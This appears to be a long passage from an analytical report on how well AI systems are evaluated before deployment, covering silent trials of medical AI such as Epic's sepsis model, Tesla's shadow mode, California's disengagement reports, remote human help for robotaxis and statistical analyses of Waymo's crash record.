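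The second result also warrants some caution. Only 75 of the 711 scans showed an obstructed kidney, so about one alarm in five was correct. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. They also treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, which overstates the amount of evidence. Their account ends before any clinical use, so it cannot show whether the hospital would have adopted a model that passed.

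### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals adopt software without first testing it on their own patients. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested it on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. According to NHLBI, the American heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) even though it sent alerts for 18% of patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

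This test exposed the problem even though it was retrospective, because it included ordinary patients and used a stricter definition of success. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if a doctor had already spotted the sepsis. The Michigan team discarded all scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning.

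Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, where the new version sent alerts to staff while the old one ran silently. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But when the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

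The new version's alerts may have raised its score because staff could see them. An alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and the study used those same orders to decide who had a suspected infection. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, so the effect was probably small. A silent trial avoids this problem because staff don't see the output. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts.

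In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version, so adoption was a poor measure of its capability, as it had been for the older mammography software.

### How researchers run silent trials

In 2026 Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* in *Nature Health*. They searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and identified 891 articles, 75 of which described a silent trial. Those 75 differed widely in their terms for the method, their reasons for using it and what they reported.

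Nearly all of the articles gave technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the system's answers against what clinicians on the spot had established about the patient, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The articles also paid less attention to how staff would work with the system or what patients thought of it. The Toronto trial was unusually broad in this respect, since the researchers timed the software (under a minute per prediction) and surveyed families, 68% of whom supported using AI in their child's care.

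A report that a system "passed" a silent trial may therefore mean only that it had a good AUC. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines for these trials exist. McCradden leads an international project, CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), that is developing some, and wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI. Only 75 trials were published in about a decade, while the FDA has cleared roughly 1,400 AI devices, so the lack of a published silent trial is little evidence against any particular product.

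### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla has run driving software in the background of its customers' cars since at least 2016. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company said that these features run "without actuating vehicle controls" and that it compares them with how people drive. Hundreds of thousands of cars were running software this way. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped in 2016 that the data would eventually persuade regulators that the technology prevents crashes.

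This works well for some tasks. In 2016 Tesla wanted its cars to brake in response to radar, but a metal sign above a dip in the road can look like an obstacle on radar. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) describes how each car noted when it would have braked, compared that with what the driver did, and sent the result to Tesla. If several drivers passed the object safely, braking would have been a mistake. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla would not let the cars act on radar alone until the data showed that "false braking events would be rare".

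This test works because the driver keeps going, which shows that the road was clear. Shadow mode can also check a prediction that the car in the next lane is about to cut in, because a few seconds later the car will either have done so or not. In both cases, the correct answer does not depend on what the hidden software would have done.

Most driving decisions are different because the driver's choice affects what happens next. Suppose a driver changes lane to pass a slow lorry, while the hidden software would have stayed behind it. The lane change alters the car's position and how surrounding drivers behave, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had stayed. The software's choice might have been just as good, or safer, or it might have led to a crash. Counting every disagreement as an error would penalise software for driving better than the human, but ignoring disagreements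 would hide its worst mistakes.

In medicine this *counterfactual problem* is usually much smaller, because hiding the software's answer does not change whether a patient has a tumour or a blocked kidney. But if doctors miss a disease that the software found, its correct answer can look like a false alarm until the illness becomes obvious. Software that recommended treatments would face the full problem, because researchers would see only the result of the treatment the doctor chose.

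### Why small driving errors disappear

Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Suppose a program always steers one degree to the right of the correct course. At 36 kilometres per hour, the car would drift about 17 centimetres sideways each second, so after five seconds it would be nearly 90 centimetres off its line, enough to take it out of many lanes. In shadow mode the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the record shows a harmless-looking one-degree error at every moment and never shows the car leaving the lane.

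Researchers call a test *open-loop* if the system's decisions do not move the car, and *closed-loop* if they do. Shadow mode is an open-loop test, as is any test on recorded driving. Researchers have known for years that results on such tests can be a poor guide to how well a system drives. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) compared two versions of a driving model on 10,000 examples of expert driving, and the version with fewer errors drove far worse. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of models in a simulator and found that two with the same average error could drive very differently. They suggest this is because average error does not distinguish random errors to the left and right, which make a car wobble slightly, from a lasting error in one direction, which causes a crash.

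Newer open-loop tests are better. NAVSIM, a widely used one, gives a system a moment from recorded driving and checks whether a car following the system's four-second plan would hit anything or leave the road. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the system plans. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for eight systems. NAVSIM ranked them in nearly the same order as a closed-loop simulator did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be identical). An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance in a similar set of seven systems.

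But a test can rank systems correctly and still make all of them look much better than they are. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and 86% to 95% of the turns they planned in NAVSIM succeeded. When the same four drove through turns in realistic simulators, they completed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rules were more lenient. Replays of the human drivers' routes passed 88% to 100% of the time. Few of the models' failures involved other traffic. Most often the car left the road or hit something beside it.

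Gao and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Rotating the car four degrees as it entered a junction made three models fail between about a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, provided the turn was in the direction that model was sensitive to. Moving the car five centimetres sideways almost never mattered. Small corrections to the models' plans, typically under two degrees, rescued about half of the failed turns. So the models could plan a turn from where a human driver would be, but often could not recover once they were slightly off course. In shadow mode, a human driver would have kept the car from going off course.

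These were research models and did not include Tesla's system, so the results show what open-loop testing can miss, but not whether Tesla's software has the same fault. The weakness may also be fairly easy to reduce. Gao and colleagues raised one model's success on turns in one simulator from 19% to 76% by retraining 5% of its parameters, partly on situations the model had driven itself into.

Closed-loop simulation can show what would have happened if the system had been driving, which shadow mode cannot, but it introduces its own errors. Many simulators rebuild scenes from recorded drives, and *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that these struggle with fast-changing or unfamiliar scenes. NVIDIA has an interest in this claim because it is presenting a different kind of simulator, but Gao and colleagues found a related problem using three simulators. The five models that had been developed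 or reported on one of them passed an average of 64% of turns there, but only 36% on the other two. A good result in one simulator may therefore partly reflect familiarity with it.

### How much a pass or a failure reveals

If capability is the limit, a medical system should do worse in a silent trial than on old scans, and should keep failing after engineers have fixed faults in the installation. If deployment is the limit, it should reach the required performance on live patients and still go unused, with the hospital giving reasons such as cost or liability.

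Suppose a capable system passes its first silent trial 60% of the time, because faults like Toronto's file format are common, and an inadequate system passes 10% of the time. If nobody uses the system, a pass multiplies the odds of a deployment limit by six, which raises its probability from 50% to 86%. A first failure raises the probability of a capability limit from 50% to only 69%, because an inadequate system is 2.25 times as likely to fail as a capable one. A second failure, after the engineers have ruled out simple faults, would raise that probability considerably.

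If a system passes a silent trial and then goes unused, that is strong evidence that deployment is holding it back, because the pass rules out the two most obvious other explanations, that the system can't cope with live data and that nobody has checked. This evidence applies only to the task and hospital in the trial, and only if the pass mark was the performance required for use. A hospital that turned down the Toronto model because four out of five alarms were false would be objecting to its capability, despite its AUC of 0.91. The hospital might also fear that doctors would trust the system too much, which a silent trial can't rule out.

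For cars, a poor result in shadow mode is useful evidence of a capability limit when events on the road show whether the system was right, as with false braking. Agreement with human drivers is much weaker evidence of capability. If 90% of capable systems and 75% of inadequate ones would agree closely with the human (again an illustration), close agreement raises the odds that a system is capable by a factor of only 1.2, which moves the probability from 50% to about 55%. Billions of miles in shadow mode would make the measured agreement more precise, but would not make it better evidence that the car can drive itself.

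## California's disengagement reports and human help for self-driving cars

Companies learn more from road tests than from shadow mode because in a road test the software drives, and a person behind the wheel takes over if something goes wrong. A *disengagement* occurs when the person takes over in this way or the software itself gives up control. California required companies to count disengagements from 2014 until 2026. Claims Journal (2020) described the published mileage and disengagement figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

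### What companies had to report

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, required a company with a testing permit to report a disengagement if the company detected a failure of the technology or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The company's annual report gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what had started the disengagement, along with each car's monthly mileage.

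Each company judged for itself whether safety had "required" a takeover of its cars. A test driver may grab the wheel when a cyclist swerves, even though the car was about to brake. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) explains that if a simulation later shows the car would have coped, some companies report the event and others don't. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has itself described the old rule much more broadly than the rule's text does. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

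The reports left out driving in simulation, on private roads and in other states. They also excluded driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision, which is why Tesla reported no test miles in 2020 even though many customers used its software. Commercial service under a deployment permit was exempt too. Waymo, Google's sister company, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Its test miles over roughly the same period totaled less than 13 million, so the disengagement reports covered at most about a fifth of its driving.

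### Why the companies' figures are not comparable

The figures below are miles driven per disengagement. The 2017 figures come from Waymo (2019) and Claims Journal (2018), and the 2019 and 2020 figures come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021). Later figures come from IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), The Robot Report, and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Dashes mark years without a figure.

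| Company | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 5,595 | 13,219 | 29,945 | about 8,000 | 17,311 | 19,234 |
| Cruise | – | 12,221 | 28,520 | 41,700 | no disengagements | – |
| Zoox | 160 | 1,596 | 1,627 | – | 177,602 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | – | 2,022 | 5,034 | – | – | 646 |
| Apple | – | 118 | 145 | – | 142 | – |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1.3 | 6.9 | 26 | – | no disengagements | – |

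In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked the person into its path, and the company lost its permit to run without drivers. Yet Cruise's disengagement report for that year, taken literally, implies that its test cars drove perfectly. The reported figures also depend on which miles are counted. Waymo's 2023 figure of 17,311 miles per disengagement counts only miles with a safety driver. Including its driverless test miles would raise the figure to about 22,900.

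Routes probably matter more. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three-quarters between 2020 and 2021, when the company did much more of its testing in San Francisco. IDTechEx suspects that dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians caused the fall. If so, the software may not have become worse. Outsiders can't correct for this, because companies gave the road type for each disengagement but not how many miles they drove on each type. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) proposes mapping each intervention and calculating a separate rate for each kind of road, and it tests this method over four months with a university's own cars.

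Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group fighting a ballot measure backed by Nuro's partner Uber, presented this as evidence that the technology was unproven. But Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, so it may have switched to different cars or harder streets.

Test drivers also differ in how readily they take over. People, not software, started 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements and run safer tests, so ranking companies by disengagements favors those whose drivers wait longer. Waymo argued in 2019 that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing" because they expose faults. Waymo had an interest in making this argument, but it is fair, since tests are meant to expose faults.

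Some of the best scores also rest on very little driving. The Chinese company AutoX ranked first in 2021 after reporting one disengagement in 50,100 miles. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for its miles per disengagement runs from about 9,000 to 2 million.

The California DMV states in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that disengagement reports are not meant for comparing companies. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally about data that regulators collect for monitoring. A low disengagement count may mean that the system is safe, that it had few opportunities to fail, or that its operator recorded fewer of its failures.

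### Converting disengagements into crashes

Even perfectly consistent disengagement counts would not measure safety, because most disengagements would not have led to a crash. The conversion needs one more number:

miles per crash = miles per disengagement / share of disengagements that would have ended in a crash

Suppose a car has one disengagement every 10,000 miles. Without its safety driver, it would crash once every 500,000 miles if 2% of disengagements would have ended in a crash, or once every 100,000 miles if 10% would have.

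*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares human drivers with Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Figures in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a summary from IIHS, the insurers' safety institute where the three work, imply that the humans had one police-reported crash about every 250,000 miles. The illustrative car would therefore be twice as safe as a human at 2%, equally safe at 4%, and two and a half times as dangerous at 10%. The break-even share, 4% for this car, would be about 8% with Waymo's 2025 disengagement rate and about 0.25% with Nuro's.

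Nobody observes this share directly, because the safety driver's takeover prevents the crash that would have counted toward it. Shadow mode has the same counterfactual problem, and rerunning the event in a simulator gives only an estimate. The total must also include crashes that the safety driver fails to prevent.

The answer depends just as much on what counts as a crash. Cruise published a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that found one crash of any severity every 15,414 miles. At that rate, the illustrative car would match humans even if 65% of its disengagements would have ended in a crash. Cruise stood to gain from a high human crash rate, but people do have many minor crashes that they never report to the police. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses a national estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles. At that rate, the car would match humans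 if 4.7% of its disengagements would have ended in a crash. The paper suggests that a safety requirement based on disengagements looks feasible at first, but warns that engineers can change the threshold at which the software disengages by itself.

### The 2026 rules

California ended disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The state's DMV concluded that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only when the test driver was responding to a *system failure*, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. Industry commenters had asked for this narrower measure. It should exclude many precautionary takeovers, but companies still have to judge which events qualify. If the software confidently misjudges a cyclist while every component is working normally, the resulting takeover might not count.

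Another new measure leaves less room for judgement. During testing on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, companies must report any braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 kilometres per hour). This threshold is the same for every company, though routes will still affect how often cars reach it.

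Companies must also report *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Unlike the old reports, the immobilisation and system-failure reports also cover commercial service. If a stopped car starts moving again after a remote worker answers its query, the stop does not count as an immobilisation.

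### Remote help at Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

SAE J3016, the industry standard that California's new definitions follow, distinguishes two kinds of remote human help for a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice and the car does the driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Cruise confirmed in November 2023 that its driverless cars requested remote assistance every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote that this help took 2% to 4% of driving time. He added that the cars often sent requests before it was clear they needed help, and that many requests resolved themselves before a worker looked at them. A year earlier, Cruise had reported almost 96,000 miles per disengagement. Both figures could be accurate, because a request for remote assistance did not count as a disengagement.

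Waymo says its remote staff answer questions from its cars, such as whether the two left lanes are blocked, while the software stays in control. Federal crash records are consistent with this. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote worker driving at the time of the crash. The reports don't cover what remote staff do on trips without a crash.

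Tesla's remote staff do sometimes drive the cars. Operators must file crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until spring 2026 Tesla was the only one that withheld all its crash descriptions, according to Electrek (2026). The descriptions released since then include two crashes in Austin in which a remote worker was driving and a safety monitor was in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes the first, in July 2025, when the worker drove over a curb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another worker took over a stopped car and hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. ArenaEV reported a third such crash, a minor scrape in Houston.

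Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five crashes by November 2026 in which a worker had taken over driving the car. Three happened after Tesla began removing safety monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the worker took over. Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five. *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Platform Aeronaut's copy of the federal record of the January crash, shows that entry. Anyone who counts crashes by this field would attribute a human's driving error to the software.

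The driver-type field is no more reliable. Motorhead reports that Tesla did not enter a remote operator in that field in two of the five cases. Teoh and colleagues found that between 2021 and 2024 every driverless crash with a "remote" code involved a Cruise car, while Waymo entered "none". The code does not distinguish remote advice from remote driving, so this difference may reflect how the companies filled in the form.

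### When human help means the software falls short

A company might keep remote assistance permanently even if better software could replace it. Suppose a car needs help 3% of the time and a remote worker costs $30 an hour. Help then costs 90 cents per hour of driving, compared with $30 for a driver in the car. Halving the need for help would save only 45 cents an hour, which may not repay the engineering work. Real costs are higher because workers must be on hand when several cars need help at once, but the savings may still be too small to justify the work. Vogt said Cruise's cars already needed help so rarely that reducing it further would bring little benefit.

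How often a car gets help is therefore less informative than what would happen without it. If the car would wait safely at the side of the road, the human mainly saves time, and the software can be good enough for a commercial service. If a person has to react within seconds to prevent a collision, that person is doing part of the driving, and the software is capability-limited even if this rarely happens. Remote driving to free a stuck car falls between these cases. The software has avoided a crash but can't finish the trip, which is a much more serious problem if the car is blocking a fire engine than if it is stuck in a car park.

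Tesla's five crashes show that its cars have needed this kind of rescue, but not how often, because the federal data leave out remote drives that end without a crash. Self Driving Cars 360 reported that Tesla told regulators it allows remote driving only below 10 miles per hour, to reposition or recover a car. That suggests Tesla uses remote driving only occasionally, for recovery, and the speeds in the two Austin crashes were within the limit.

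### Trends within one company

Changes over time at one company are easier to interpret than differences between companies. Suppose a company reports five disengagements for every serious software error, because it has cautious drivers and broad definitions, while a competitor reports one for every two errors. If both report the same disengagement rate, the competitor's software makes ten times as many errors. But if the first company's reported rate halves while its drivers, routes and definitions stay the same, its software is making about half as many errors. An outsider can conclude this without knowing the five-to-one ratio.

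Waymo's disengagement rate halved between 2017 and 2018 while its California test mileage more than tripled. The company says it was seeking out difficult places then, so the true improvement may have been larger. In 2021 the rate rose to its worst level since 2017, which shows how a change of route can distort comparisons between years. California's utilities regulator evidently gave that rise little weight, since it let Waymo charge for rides with a safety driver in early 2022.

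Cruise came closer to holding its routes constant because it had tested in San Francisco from the beginning. Its miles per disengagement rose about eightfold between 2019 and 2022, yet it lost its driverless permit after a crash in 2023. A trend in disengagements mostly reflects errors common enough for test drivers to encounter, so it may reveal little about rare events such as a pedestrian being trapped under the car. Cruise also referred to "reportable" disengagements, and outsiders could not check whether it used the same definition each year.

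If capability is holding a company back, its disengagement rate on familiar streets should stop improving before the cars are safe enough to run empty, and remote staff should have to keep rescuing them. If deployment is the obstacle, the rate should keep improving and human help should shrink to quick answers, while the company still waits for permits. A single year's figure is about equally likely in both cases, so it should barely change the odds. Several years of improvement on fixed routes might favour a deployment limit by only 1.5 to 1, which moves even odds to 60%, because software can improve quickly and still not be good enough. Frequent remote driving on ordinary streets would be stronger evidence, perhaps 4 to 1 for a capability limit, which moves even odds to 80%. Tesla's crash reports show only that remote driving happens, so for its robotaxis 2 to 1, or 67%, is more reasonable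 until the company publishes how often its staff take the controls.

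## Waymo's crash record and the miles needed to prove safety

Once a company removes the safety driver, outsiders can divide crashes by miles driven instead of guessing which takeovers prevented a crash. But fatal crashes are very rare. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or about one every 92 million miles, so even a dangerous fleet could drive tens of millions of miles without killing anyone.

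### How many miles would be enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. Their report for the American research institute RAND, *Driving to Safety*, starts with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a death.

Let *F* be the chance of a failure in any one mile, so that *R* = 1 − *F* is the chance of getting through a mile safely. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence *C* that the cars are no worse than the benchmark needs a clean record so long that cars exactly at the benchmark would achieve it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

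*R*ⁿ = 1 − *C*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For the human death rate, *R* is 0.9999999891. With *C* at 95%, *n* is 275 million miles. Over that distance, cars as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average, and none about 5% of the time.

By the same reasoning, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

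Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate accurately, and how many to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. They asked the same questions about injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
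| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

"Driving to Safety" calculates that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. It concludes that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before putting them on sale.

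### Why safer cars are harder to measure

The accuracy of an estimated rate depends on the number of failures, not directly on the number of miles. If a fleet has *x* deaths, chance alone typically moves that count up or down by about the square root of *x*, so the relative error shrinks only as deaths accumulate. For a 95% range of plus or minus a fraction *δ*, and a true rate of *λ* deaths per mile, the formula is:

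*n* = (1.96 / *δ*)² / *λ*

With *δ* at 0.2, the numerator is 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. As the software improves, an equally accurate estimate of its death rate takes more miles, because it still requires 96 deaths and they happen less often. A car twice as safe would have to drive 17.6 billion miles.

Showing that a car is *better than people* is a different task, and it gets easier as the car improves. The miles needed depend on the test's *statistical power*, the chance that it will detect a difference that really exists. If a fleet were truly 20% safer than people, a test after 5 billion miles would have 50% power, so it would fail to show the improvement half the time. Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles raise the power to 80%. Reaching 80% power would take 215 billion miles if the fleet were only 5% safer. If it had 80% fewer deaths than people,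 about 580 million miles would be enough, according to an exact calculation.

Regulators could also require only evidence that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock mention this kind of test, and the MASAI trial used one for mammograms. If regulators accepted a margin of 20%, a fleet that was truly 20% safer than human drivers would need about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

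### Waymo's mileage and fatal crashes

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) by the end of June. At Kalra and Paddock's rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. The total is just short of the 275 million miles they calculated, so even a record with no deaths would have narrowly missed 95% confidence. Before 2026, Waymo had driven too few miles for its death record to show that it was safer by this standard, however well the cars drove.

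Waymo had reported about 171 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added 100 million in six months. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and more than 40 years to drive 8.8 billion.

Driverless Waymos have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025, an empty Waymo and a car behind it were waiting at a red light in San Francisco. According to Waymo, an SUV driver hit them at high speed, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls this the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. Another happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports Waymo's account that an empty Waymo was turning right and had yielded to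 a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another car struck the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

Both crashes belong in the comparison even though, on these accounts, the Waymo did nothing wrong in either. Human crash statistics include careful drivers hit by someone else, so leaving such cases out for Waymo alone would make it look safer than it is. Federal rules also require companies to report crashes regardless of fault, NBC Bay Area notes.

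Two deaths when three were expected is no evidence that Waymo's fleet differs from human drivers, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have two or fewer 43% of the time. The evidence that Waymo is safer is stronger against a benchmark from the crash data that Teoh and colleagues collected for Waymo's cities, where 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the first benchmark partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways. It implies six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, and a fleet at that rate would have two or fewer only 6% of the time. If a third fatal crash has gone unnoticed, the relevant probability is that of three or fewer, which is 15%.

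Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Instead, it counts deaths under "serious injury or worse". It argues that counting serious injuries alone would be misleading, because a system that killed people but rarely injured them would look safe. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three crashes in this combined category, when human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo adds a crash to the category only once it has the police report. The three should include both known fatal crashes, so there has been at most one other, unless Waymo is still waiting for a report.

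Luck cannot plausibly explain three crashes instead of 58. A fleet that avoided nearly all serious injuries probably also had fewer deaths than human drivers, though the result doesn't prove that Waymo prevents deaths at the same rate as serious injuries. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence because Waymo ran the simulations itself and no one can check what would really have happened.

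### What IIHS found in 50 million miles

The best independent evidence comes from the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, which covers July 2021 to December 2024. They wanted to compare Waymo with human drivers using crashes of every severity, which are common enough to count. But the federal crash reports include much smaller incidents than police records do, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park.

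The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all companies. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and contractors sometimes report the same incident. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, and two more whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

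For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%) and counted all of them as reportable. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

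Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Chance typically shifts a count of 64 by about its square root, which is 8, or 12.5%. The study's 95% range for the ratio of the two rates is 0.25 to 0.40, which means a crash rate 60% to 75% lower for Waymo.

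The table gives the results by city. The ranges are calculated from the study's counts and treat the human rates as exact.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
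| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | about 4% more | 87% fewer to 274% more |

Waymo's poor result in Austin is very weak evidence about its safety because it is based on only two crashes. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have crashed about half as often as people. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

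The evidence on cyclists is similar. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and its uncertainty range ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's own data to June 2026 include nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, although that difference could be due to chance. If Waymos often braked for no reason, other drivers would probably rear-end them more often than they rear-end each other.

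Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 later crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo hitting someone and plausibly sharing the blame. The other possible mistakes were mostly stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The descriptions come from Waymo's own reports and may favour the company, though there is little room for interpretation when a car is hit from behind at a red light.

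### Disputes over the human benchmark

The researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable probably doesn't explain Waymo's advantage. They excluded 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, and the advantage would disappear only if 139 of those, or 45%, were serious enough to report. Federal records suggest that fewer were, since they show police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers rejected across all companies, compared with 68% of those they were sure were reportable. The researchers also counted uncertain cases as reportable, which raised Waymo's crash rate. With only the 25 definite cases, it would have been 88% below the human rate.

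Federal estimates suggest that about half of all crashes, and 32% of those with injuries, go unreported. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by asking which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo instead multiplies the human rate for injury crashes by about 1.5 to account for the unreported ones. The national estimate may be wrong for any one city, but it makes little difference to the conclusion, because Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the adjustment.

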